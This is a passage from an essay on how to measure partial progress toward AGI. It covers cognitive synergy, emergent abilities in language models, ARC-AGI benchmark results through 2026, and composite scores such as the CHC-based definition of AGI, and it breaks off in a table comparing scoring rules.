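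Goertzel and Wigmore expected people to suspect them of making excuses. They wrote that their motivation was "not a desire to avoid testing our AGI software", and that they would love to have a rigorous test and would celebrate if anyone found one. There is no reason to doubt them, and Goertzel had proposed tests himself. But the hypothesis lets even a sincere team work indefinitely without results.

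In a comment under the post, Richard Loosemore raised a further problem. Builders want a small change in design to be enough to make a system's behaviour slightly better. Loosemore expected that this would often not be true of general intelligence. A team tuning its system would get stuck, with nothing it tried making any difference, because the design of the slightly better system would be very different from its own. He called this a "You Can't Get There From Here" trap.

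Goertzel and Wigmore had treated trickiness mainly as a problem for measurement. On Loosemore's account it is also a problem for building, since engineers can't improve a design by small adjustments if small adjustments never help. The missing tests would then be poor evidence that AGI is infeasible, but the trickiness that explains them would still make AGI harder to build. Goertzel agreed that the trickiness was deep, but thought careful analysis could still find designs that work.

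Loosemore planned to stay close to the design of the human brain. Evolution had found that design by trial and error, so small changes to it would probably have fairly small effects. This argument is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that an unfinished mind is useless. Evolution can't preserve a useless organ for millions of years just because it will be valuable later, so simpler brains must have been useful to the animals that had them.

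Tom Michael, who worked in neuropsychological assessment, compared the problem to brain injury. Damage to any of several areas can impair working memory, which suggests that those areas have to work together. A rarer symptom such as confabulation, in which patients sincerely describe things that never happened, might come from damage to one small area. Clinicians can reliably detect trouble with planning but find it very hard to tell which underlying process is damaged. Michael wanted simpler tasks that would isolate each process, but noticed that simple tasks are also the easiest for narrow AI.

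This is good evidence for synergy in abilities such as planning, but not for the claim about two thirds of a brain. Clinicians can test people with brain injuries because most of them can still do a great deal. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to treat severe epilepsy, and many of those children go on to walk, talk and attend school. The human brain is therefore a poor example of something that works only when complete. But a growing brain can reorganise itself, which a machine with missing parts might not be able to do, so the comparison doesn't settle what an unfinished AGI would be like.

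### Emergent abilities in language models

Language models later provided a much better test case, because developers built them in many sizes and could compare their abilities. As the models grew, their error in predicting the next word fell smoothly, but some skills seemed to appear all at once. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), gives three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, got 1 percent of the sums right. One with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent.

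One example from Wei and colleagues fits the advice about intermediate results. In a test called Word in Context, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its makers suggested that its design or training objective might be to blame. Google then trained a much larger model, PaLM, without the design change they had recommended. PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version still failed, but the full-size model beat chance. The earlier flat results were therefore not proof that the approach was wrong.

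*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps came mainly from how researchers scored the tests. If a model has to get every digit of an answer right, its score is roughly the chance of getting one digit right, raised to the power of the number of digits, as in the ten-step task. More than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave a mark only if the model's top choice was correct.

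Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting how many digits were wrong, and the jumps turned into steady improvement. More test questions showed that even the small models did better than chance. The researchers also created apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough score. Schaeffer told Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that bigger models perform better, but that there is no evidence yet that they are more than the sum of their parts.

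That comes close to denying cognitive synergy, which is more than the experiments showed. They found that the output improved gradually, digit by digit, but didn't examine how components inside the network combined to produce it. Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact matching could make small gains look like a jump, but they called this an incomplete explanation because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks.

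A Korean test shows the ten-step pattern in real models. In *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, Son, Ko and Choi (2025) wrote questions about holidays, calendars and ages that took about five to seven steps to solve. Models below a certain amount of training computation got almost nothing right, and scores rose sharply above it. But the smaller models' accuracy at each step predicted the larger models' accuracy well for every step except the last. Son and colleagues suggest that errors had accumulated over the earlier steps. With only 50 questions of each type, the weak models' zeros may partly reflect too few attempts, but testing each step did show progress that the final score did not reflect.

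### Where the dispute stood by 2026

Researchers still disagree about how suddenly these abilities appear, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) favours the view that some of the jumps are mirages, but not all.

Berti and colleagues think the case for a mirage was weaker than it looked. If a model adds 4,237 and 5,487 and answers 2,724 instead of 9,724, scoring by the number of wrong digits treats the answer as nearly right, though it is off by 7,000. They also describe experiments by Du and colleagues in which performance on some tests stayed near chance until a model's prediction error fell below a certain level. The jump still appeared under two scoring methods that gave credit for partial confidence in the right answer.

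Chance can affect whether a model learns a general method. Developers usually train only one model of each size, so nobody knows whether another attempt would have turned out the same. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks to add long numbers, changing only the random starting point and the order of the training examples. They trained the networks on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that had learned a general method and a group that had not, with few in between. The split remained when the researchers used a smooth score.

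As the networks grew, the proportion that succeeded rose gradually. A single series of networks could therefore show a sudden jump even though the chance of success was changing slowly. Zhao and colleagues also found that no network succeeded below a certain size, which was much smaller than the size at which most did. Training many copies of a system and counting the successes might therefore reveal progress before a typical copy shows any. This works for small networks, but hardly anyone could afford to train a leading language model hundreds of times.

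Researchers also found something like synergy inside the networks. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which a model has to continue a sequence it has seen before. The model needs both a component that looks back at the previous item and another that copies what came next last time. Its chance of answering correctly stayed very low for most of its training, then rose sharply when both components appeared.

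Baherwani and colleagues then took a copy of the model saved just before the jump and gave it the later version's attention patterns, which determine which parts of the input the model uses. The earlier model could then do most of the task, so the rest of the network was ready before the jump. This resembles having a person stand in for a missing component. But the researchers could do it only because they had the finished component from later in training, and nobody has a finished AGI to take parts from.

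These are single skills in small networks, and broader evidence looks smoother. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang examined several thousand models on twelve tests and found no sharp transition on any of them. They may have missed some, because they pooled models that had different training, which would blur jumps that happened at different sizes. Still, even if each skill appears suddenly, a model that gains thousands of them at different times will improve fairly steadily overall. General intelligence would appear suddenly only if many skills arrived together.

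Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object that the dispute uses the wrong idea of emergence. In complexity science, a property emerges when a simpler description of a system becomes good enough to predict it. For example, engineers can describe flowing water by its pressure and speed without tracking every molecule. Emergence in this sense doesn't have to be sudden. Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence, which uses a few general ideas to solve many problems. They think language models have shown emergent capabilities at best, and compare them to a large collection of calculators. If that is right, a model could pass thousands of tests without being partway to general intelligence. But their distinction depends on what happens inside the system, so it can't provide the theory-independent measure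 that Goertzel and Wigmore wanted.

### Are language models unfinished AGIs?

Language models were useful for many tasks well before anyone could reasonably call them human-level. By 2023 they could draft letters, explain code and summarise documents, although they made mistakes that a careful child would avoid. That year, DeepMind researchers placed ChatGPT at the lowest level of general AI on their scale. If ChatGPT was a partly built AGI, then an AGI can be very useful before it is complete.

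Tricky cognitive synergy also implies that, for every task, some simpler program will beat an unfinished general system. This is true of some tasks. Chess programs easily beat language models at chess, and GPT-4o, given only a short instruction, did slightly worse than ELIZA in the Turing test. But no narrow program writes better essays on arbitrary subjects than language models do, or explains a stranger's code more clearly.

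A defender of the hypothesis can deny that language models are on the way to AGI. The defender may be right, in which case the models' usefulness would not be evidence about unfinished AGIs. But if defenders exclude every useful system for the same reason until a finished AGI exists, the hypothesis can't be tested before then.

A better defence is that a small language model is a complete system of modest ability, not part of a larger one, just as a chimpanzee's brain is not a human brain with parts missing. Removing a third of a large model's layers, by contrast, might well ruin it. This distinction is reasonable for the example of ten components, but Goertzel and Wigmore extended their claim to systems without separate parts, in which some underlying quantity increases continuously. Language models are much like that. They became more useful as developers increased their size, data and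 training, long before they could match people.

An anonymous commenter under the 2011 post suggested that progress might be hard to measure for OpenCog, because it relied on synergy, but not for other approaches. This now looks like the best reading of the evidence. Synergy may be a feature of some designs for general intelligence, particularly those assembled from specialised parts, rather than of general intelligence itself. A team using such a design might still have to wait a long time for results, but it could no longer assume that every other team must do the same.

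None of this rules out that a system already useful when two thirds complete could still change dramatically late in development. Current models may lack something important, such as the ability to keep learning from experience, and adding it might suddenly improve everything else they do.

### How often technology jumps

History gives a rough idea of how surprising such a jump would be. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for abrupt progress in 38 technological trends and measured each jump by how many years early it came. For example, if a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it reached that level 95 years early. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead.

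On average, each trend in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) had a large, clear jump about once in a thousand years, though these jumps accounted for around 14 percent of all the progress. The researchers chose trends that they thought likely to contain jumps, so the figures are a loose upper limit for technology in general. But most of the jumps came after 1800, so an average over much longer histories may understate the modern rate. The two AI trends in the study were smooth. The best chess programs never got more than ten years ahead of trend between 1984 and 2018, and AlexNet, a celebrated image-recognition network from 2012, was only a few years ahead.

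AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts the default chance of a large jump quite low and finds the arguments that AGI is different "uncompelling, but not decisively so". That seems fair, but the default excludes jumps that occur when a measure first rises from zero, and a system that can do almost nothing until it is nearly finished would make a similar kind of jump.

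Some of the historical jumps were also predictable. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger liners. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for 16 years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could cross it non-stop. The first intercontinental missile flight, in 1957, brought a similar jump, which Grace thinks people could have foreseen by tracking the speed of rockets. In both cases, a test of the complete task showed no progress while the parts were measurably improving.

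Nuclear weapons are the best example of something that works only when nearly complete. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. A chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, and two thirds of that will not explode. But physicists could measure how close they were. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor layer by layer, measured the neutrons as it grew, and predicted the layer at which the reaction would sustain itself. They could do this because they had a good theory of chain reactions. AGI researchers have no comparable theory, so if general intelligence has something like a critical mass, they can't tell how close they are to it.

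## Tests of learning on unfamiliar tasks

Nobody can write a special-purpose program for a task they have never heard of. An examiner could therefore give a system tasks that are new to both the system and its developers, and score how efficiently it learns them. A half-built AGI could at least begin to learn these tasks, while a narrow program would have no ready-made solution.

In 2011 Goertzel predicted that scores on such tests would stay very low until a developing AGI reached some critical level, and then jump. If so, the tests might reveal an AGI that was nearly finished, but they wouldn't show whether an earlier one was a quarter or half of the way there. The best-known test of this kind dates from 2019, so there are now seven years of results to compare with the prediction.

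### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of a machine's intelligence, because its makers can raise that skill as much as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. A person has to learn to play chess well, but a chess program can play well without having learned anything. Chollet thought this explained the AI effect. People stop being impressed by a chess program because they correctly notice that the intelligence belonged to the programmers.

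Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. The definition has four terms:

- **Scope** is the range of tasks on which we judge the system.
- **Priors** are what the system knows before it starts to learn a task.
- **Experience** is the data or practice it gets while learning.
- **Generalization difficulty** is how far the situations it must finally handle differ from those it has prepared for.

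Leaving out some weights, a system that reaches the required skill on a task earns roughly

generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over all the tasks in its scope. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn a new card game equally well, one after 20 hands and the other after two million. The first is more intelligent. A third program, whose author wrote in a winning strategy, might need no practice at all, but the strategy counts as a large prior and there is little left to generalize.

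Chollet's exact measure, like Legg and Hutter's formula, relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it. His practical substitute was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles meant to require only knowledge that everyone has from early childhood. If all test takers start with about the same relevant knowledge and see the same few examples, differences in their scores should come from how well they learn.

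Chollet's definition is neutral about how a system learns, which brings it close to the theory-independent measure that Goertzel and Wigmore wanted. But it assumes a view of generality that gives little credit for the variety of tasks a system can already do, and people who care mainly about that variety have no reason to accept the definition.

### Versions 1 and 2

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each an input and its output, and then an input on its own. The test taker has to work out the rule, which might be to keep only the largest shape, and draw the missing output. The grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. The rules involve ideas such as objects, symmetry and containment, and don't rely on words or cultural symbols.

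Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old ones shouldn't help much. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests. It publishes some puzzles for practice and keeps others secret for scoring. It tests commercial models on one secret set, which might leak because those models run on their owners' computers. It guards another set more closely and uses it only in competitions, where entries run offline.

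Version 1 remained difficult for AI for about five years. According to the foundation's report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the secret puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. Language models improved at almost everything else in those years but stayed poor at ARC. Scores rose in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem step by step before answering. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 had scored 97.5 percent by July 2026.

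Version 2, released in March 2025, had the same format, but its rules took more steps to work out. People needed about five minutes per puzzle, up from 30 seconds. The best of the 1,455 teams in that year's contest scored 24 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Opus 5 reached 90.4 percent the following July. In December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won the contest's grand prize with 91.25 percent on hidden puzzles, as EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports. Both versions were then saturated, meaning the leading systems scored too high for the test to separate them.

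Some of this progress may have come from training on puzzles similar to the secret ones. A developer can ask a model to invent ARC-style puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. The foundation believes something like this happened, perhaps unintentionally. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta. That is ARC's colour code, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. The model had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training, so the puzzles were much more familiar to it than their designers intended.

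### Games without instructions

For version 3, released in March 2026, the foundation replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win, and has to work out the rules and the goal by exploring, then plan a way to reach the goal. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

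To keep the games novel, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of them and be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. They also tested the games with random play, which they wanted to succeed less than once in 10,000 attempts on levels after the introductory one. They published only 25 games, made these easier than the rest, and kept two sets of 55 secret. The secret games have many rules that never appear in the public ones.

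The score measures how many actions a player needs on first meeting a game. Thinking is free, but each move counts. For a level that a system completes, the score is

(human number of actions ÷ system's number of actions)²

If people typically need 10 actions to complete a level and a system needs 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25 percent. If it needs 100, it scores 1 percent. Squaring further lowers the score of a system that tries everything until something works. Official runs stop at five times the human number of actions to save money, so the system that needs 100 would actually score zero for the level.

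Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A system that matched people on the first level of every game and then got stuck would score under 7 percent overall.

To set a human baseline, the foundation brought more than 450 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, once each and without training. Participants received a fee for the session and $5 for each game they finished. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

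### From under 1 percent to over 80

The best model at launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent in ARC Prize's May study, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Opus 4.8 brought the first small improvement a month later. According to a summary in Backlist's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it treated a game as objects and systems, whereas its predecessor had treated it as pictures, and it succeeded on some early levels.

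Scores then rose very quickly. The Decoder gives 7.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and around 20 percent for Anthropic's Fable models. Opus 5 passed both scores on July 24. In early September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score more than twice that of Opus 5. The December figure in the table comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Score on secret games, standard setup |
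|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| June | Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

Astra scored 99.9 percent with a different setup that let it keep its private reasoning from one move to the next. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes in its own shorthand, recording the position of each object and the exact sequence of moves it planned.

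The foundation had expected machines to need far more actions than people even after they could finish the games. Programs that search by brute force still do, but the leading models showed what the foundation called a "more binary-like pattern", in which a model either fails to understand how a game works or understands it and then plays about as efficiently as a person. Partial understanding seems to save few moves in these games.

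### Criticisms of the baseline

Three weeks after launch, the foundation changed the human baseline for each level from the second-best player to the median player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level, an early guess determined whether the player could still reach the shortest solution, so a lucky run could set a standard that skill alone couldn't meet.

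The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100 to 115 percent. Under the old limit, players who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still finished below 100, because their good levels could not make up for the bad one. Together the two changes added about half a percentage point to scores. No model was above 1 percent at the time, so the foundation can't have made the changes to help or hurt a leading system.

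A more serious problem is that "human" here means people collectively. The foundation says that people can solve 100 percent of the games, but it kept a game if at least two of the people who tried it finished every level. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the secret ones, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of the 14 who tried another did.

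The median number of actions is also a demanding standard, because it leaves out everyone who failed the level. A typical person would therefore score well below 100 percent. This doesn't affect comparisons between models, but it means that the gap between people and models at launch was smaller than 100 to 0.5, though still enormous. It also means that the table doesn't show when models overtook the average player. The foundation could fix this by publishing the average score of individual players on the secret games.

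### Criticisms of the setup

A language model needs a harness, software that shows it each new screen and passes on its moves. The foundation's standard harness gives every model the same short prompt and carries over only what the model writes in its visible reply. OpenAI objected to this setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a well-known open problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture, and had beaten the game *Pokémon FireRed*, so OpenAI was confused by its low score on simple puzzle games.

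OpenAI turned on two settings that customers can use. One keeps the model's reasoning between moves, and the other condenses a long history so that it fits in the model's working memory. Sol's scores tripled. In the official results for one public game, no leading model had got past the first level. Sol completed all six levels with the two settings on. Eight of the 11 people who tried that game had finished it.

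ARC Prize now reports results both ways. It defends the standard harness as the fairest comparison between companies, and thinks a future AGI should manage with its own visible notes. That is reasonable for ranking models, but OpenAI has the better argument about comparing models with people, because the people in San Francisco could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The choice of harness makes a large difference even for the newest models. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard harness and 100 percent with the other, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8 and 97.5 percent.

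Some harnesses help a model in a much less general way. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three public games. In a variant of a game they hadn't seen, it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent, but in another unseen game the model scored 0 with or without it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report 99 percent on the public games in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, using a harness that makes a model write down each game's rules as a program and test them against what happens. The method is a sensible way to learn almost any game, but its designers knew what kind of game to expect. Scores on the public games are also weak evidence. To make this point, the foundation released a program that scores 100 percent on all of them by replaying human players' moves.

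### Progress toward AGI or progress on ARC

According to the foundation, ARC was most informative in 2024, when models that reason step by step arrived. Scores on most other benchmarks had been rising for years as models grew, so they did not clearly mark the change. ARC scores had barely moved before then, but rose with the new models. ARC Prize (2025) says the test pinpointed the arrival of these systems, which went on to become very useful for programming. If that is right, version 1 detected a real advance in general ability, but this is only one case, and the people who run the test picked it out afterwards.

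In December 2026, four contest teams passed 85 percent on version 2 with systems built for ARC that could run offline on modest hardware. A network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69 percent on a public leaderboard. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that scored 13.33 percent on public puzzles. A high score on version 2 therefore can't distinguish a general system from a specialised one, so the test had much the same weakness as the older tests that narrow programs passed.

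Version 3 has held up better. In a 2025 trial of its games, the winning program was a small network that learned which actions changed the screen. It scored 12.58 percent on hidden games, far more than the leading language models scored at launch on a different set of games. This is what one would expect from tricky cognitive synergy, the idea that a simpler program beats an unfinished general one at any given task. A year later, the general models had easily overtaken the small network.

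The strongest contest entries of 2026 also relied on general-purpose language models. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs, which won the year's first interim prize, found that its hand-designed tools made the model play worse. It got better results by letting the model improvise and by switching to a better model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on version 3's public leaderboard using a compressed open model. The system's agents keep files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses as they play. Frieder credits the result to many engineering choices working together, so the score still partly reflects the engineer's work.

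A high score on version 3 is decent evidence that the system contains a fairly general model. It is weaker evidence about how far that model is from AGI, because the games, unlike most jobs, have fixed rules and a definite way to win. To its credit, the foundation said at launch that saturating the test would not prove that AGI had arrived, and it repeated this when Astra came close to doing so.

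The versions also share no common scale. The foundation aims to measure the gap that remains between machines and people, which it calls a moving target by definition. Each version contains tasks that people can do and current models fail, so scores begin near zero. A score of 24 percent on version 2 can't be compared with the same score on version 3, and neither means 24 percent of the way to AGI. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo had warned about replacing tests in this way. ARC's designers have a better defence than most, because they have kept the same definition of intelligence throughout and their series has a natural end. By Chollet's standard, AGI will have arrived if people can no longer think of anything that humans learn easily and machines don't.

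Version 1 of ARC lasted about five years, version 2 about 16 months, and version 3 less than six months, if one counts Astra's 99.9 percent. The shorter times could mean that few tasks are left that are easy for humans but hard for AI, or that ARC has become famous and companies now work on each new version from the day it appears. Faisal reports that the foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027, on inventing new ideas. How long it lasts will be informative about progress only if someone can separate these two explanations.

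### Whether Goertzel's jump happened

At first sight, the results for version 3 fit the prediction closely. The best scores stayed near zero for months, then rose from 0.43 percent at the start of May to 62.7 percent at the start of September. The foundation called Astra a "step-function change".

Part of the jump comes from the scoring. If a system needs four times as many actions as people do on every level, it scores about 6 percent. Halving its actions raises the score by 19 points, to 25 percent, and halving them again raises it by 75 points, to 100 percent. The extra weight on later levels has a similar effect, since a system can't reach them until it has passed the early ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same problem in other tests of language models, and their remedy would work here too. Researchers could count the levels each model completed, without squaring or weighting,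 and see how much of the jump remained.

The standard harness probably also lowered the early scores. OpenAI's two settings tripled Sol's results without changing the model, so Sol had learned more about the games than its official score showed. Scores also rose in several steps, at 1.5, 7.8, roughly 20 and 30.2 percent. The rise was very steep, with only weeks between steps, but someone watching closely in June and July could have seen it happening.

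Even if the jump was real, it doesn't fit Goertzel's reason for expecting one. He thought an unfinished AGI would be nearly useless until its parts started working together, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already proving theorems when it scored 7.8 percent. If general intelligence had a single critical level, scores on all three versions should also have jumped at about the same time. Instead, scores took off on version 1 in late 2024, on version 2 over the following year and a half, and on version 3 in the summer of 2026. That looks more like a series of separate abilities, each appearing rather suddenly.

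A defender of Goertzel could reply that none of these models is a nearly complete AGI, so the jump he had in mind is still to come. That is possible, and a fourth version might show it. But if so, large jumps on surprise tasks can also happen when AGI is not close, so the next jump will be hard to interpret.

### Surprises that stay surprising

A fixed benchmark of unfamiliar tasks becomes more familiar over time. When models were first tested on the games of version 3 in March 2026, the only public benchmark to practise on was a small preview. By the summer every developer knew that the games involved exploring a coloured grid to find out its rules. The individual games were still secret, but a company could generate thousands of similar ones for training. The foundation tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect what a company trained its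 model on.

Other people have proposed changing the kind of task each time. In 2022 the forecasting website Metaculus planned a yearly event at which AI systems would face tasks that their developers had not seen in advance. As long as the organisers kept thinking of different tasks, developers could prepare only by making their systems better at learning in general. But one year's tasks may be harder than another's, so a rise in scores might not show that the systems had improved. It would help to give that year's tasks to a new group of people as well, since the organisers could then compare the systems with people instead of with the previous year's systems.

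Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep learning team, has proposed the Turing-AGI Test, in which a judge makes up a task for either a machine or a skilled professional. The test taker has a computer with internet access and software such as a web browser and a video-call program. Over several days, the judge might train the test taker to answer calls for a company, then have it take the calls, with feedback from the judge. The machine passes if it does the work as well as the professional.

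Ng's test is much closer to real work than a puzzle game, and developers can't train a machine for a job that the judge hasn't invented yet. However, each attempt takes days of skilled people's time, and some judges will make the test harder than others. It is also another final test, which a machine either passes or fails. To measure partial progress with it, examiners would have to run it on many jobs and report how many a machine could learn, or how much training it needed compared with a person. The second measure is Chollet's, applied to jobs instead of coloured grids.

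## Broad sets of tests and what a combined score means

Builders can usually write a narrow program that passes one known test, but passing fifty different tests takes much more work. In the discussion that followed Goertzel and Wigmore's 2011 post, Russell Wallace argued that partial progress toward general intelligence was hard to evaluate because a system that aces one test might be unable to do anything else. He thought only a compound test, made up of many different tasks, could be even somewhat reliable.

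Adams and colleagues meant their rough scale of progress for a compound test. On this scale, 25 percent was interesting, 50 percent very substantial and 90 percent almost there. The percentages refer to a list of 14 areas of competency, such as memory, reasoning, communication and social interaction. A system at 50 percent would perform well on tasks that cover seven of these areas, in several of the scenarios.

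### The big switch statement

Adams and colleagues realised that someone could write a separate narrow program for each task on a list and join them with a big switch statement, which is code that checks which task has come up and runs the program for it. Sanghi and Dowe's IQ program, which had a fixed method for each type of question, already worked roughly like this.

The objection is strongest in the middle of the scale. Goertzel wrote in the comments that if examiners average a system's results on many narrow tasks, an AGI won't beat a "grab-bag of specialized programs" until it is "rather advanced". A half-built AGI would therefore rank below the grab-bag, even though only the AGI is on its way to general intelligence.

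Adams and colleagues left open the possibility that human intelligence works somewhat like a big switch statement, but they did not want to encourage the approach. They also pointed out that many of their competency areas involve learning, so the programs behind the switch would have to learn a good deal. This makes the tests harder to game, but a builder could still write one program that learns to stack blocks and another that learns to solve textbook problems.

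Their advice on choosing tasks offers better protection. They recommended a few dozen closely related, fairly broad tasks in a setting the builders had not seen, such as an arbitrary preschool. If a robot has to find a ball, remember who moved it and explain this to a child, its programs for vision, memory and language must share information. Connecting them that well begins to look like building a general system. Surprise tasks would also help, since each one requires another program behind the switch.

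People can make a similar mistake when they add up one company's achievements. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra's results with a long list of proposed tests. It warns that abilities shown by several systems are not necessarily abilities of any one of them. For example, a stronger internal model found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, while Astra helped to formalise and check it. Crediting Astra with both would treat OpenAI's separate models, and the staff who choose between them, as a single system.

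### Ten abilities and one percentage

*A Definition of AGI*, an October 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, proposes a score on which 100 percent means AGI. The abilities it scores come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests and grew out of a century of research into which test scores correlate in people. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. One standard version has 16 broad abilities (*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, 2026). Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and smell, and turned the rest into ten domains worth ten points each.

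They then divided each domain's points among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth four points, deduction two, understanding other people's beliefs two, planning one, and adapting to unstated rules one. GPT-5 earned seven of the ten points, losing two for induction and one for adapting.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
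| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
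| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Write down a recorded talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The points are not equally hard to earn, so a score of 57 percent does not mean that GPT-5 is just over halfway to AGI. GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, and ten of those came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. A developer can add speech recognition as a separate program that runs when the input is speech. Storing new long-term memories seems to be harder. Both models scored zero on it, and Hendrycks and colleagues call it perhaps the most significant bottleneck.

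Each domain's score is also capped. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would not have raised its score. The cap makes sense on a scale that ends at the level of a well-educated adult, because it limits how far excellence in one domain can make up for weakness in another. But it means some of the most impressive advances of 2026 would leave the score unchanged.

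Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, but don't supply a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a model by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes the score harder to train for, but two graders may reach different totals, and somebody has to do the grading. The score is not much use as a measure of progress if nobody applies it to new models, and in August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still relied on the published scores in November.

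The score is hard to game by quietly dropping a domain that a favourite model fails, because psychologists drew up the list of abilities before the argument about AGI began. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the score credit for this, but adds that it measures how many domains a system covers and doesn't require the system's skills to carry over to new conditions. A system made of ten separate programs, one for each domain, could therefore cover all ten.

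### How the scoring rule picks the winner

Suppose two systems take three tests. System A scores 40 on each, while system B scores 90, 20 and 10.

| Scoring rule | System A | System B | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 40 | 40 | Neither |
| Geometric mean | 40 | 26 | A |
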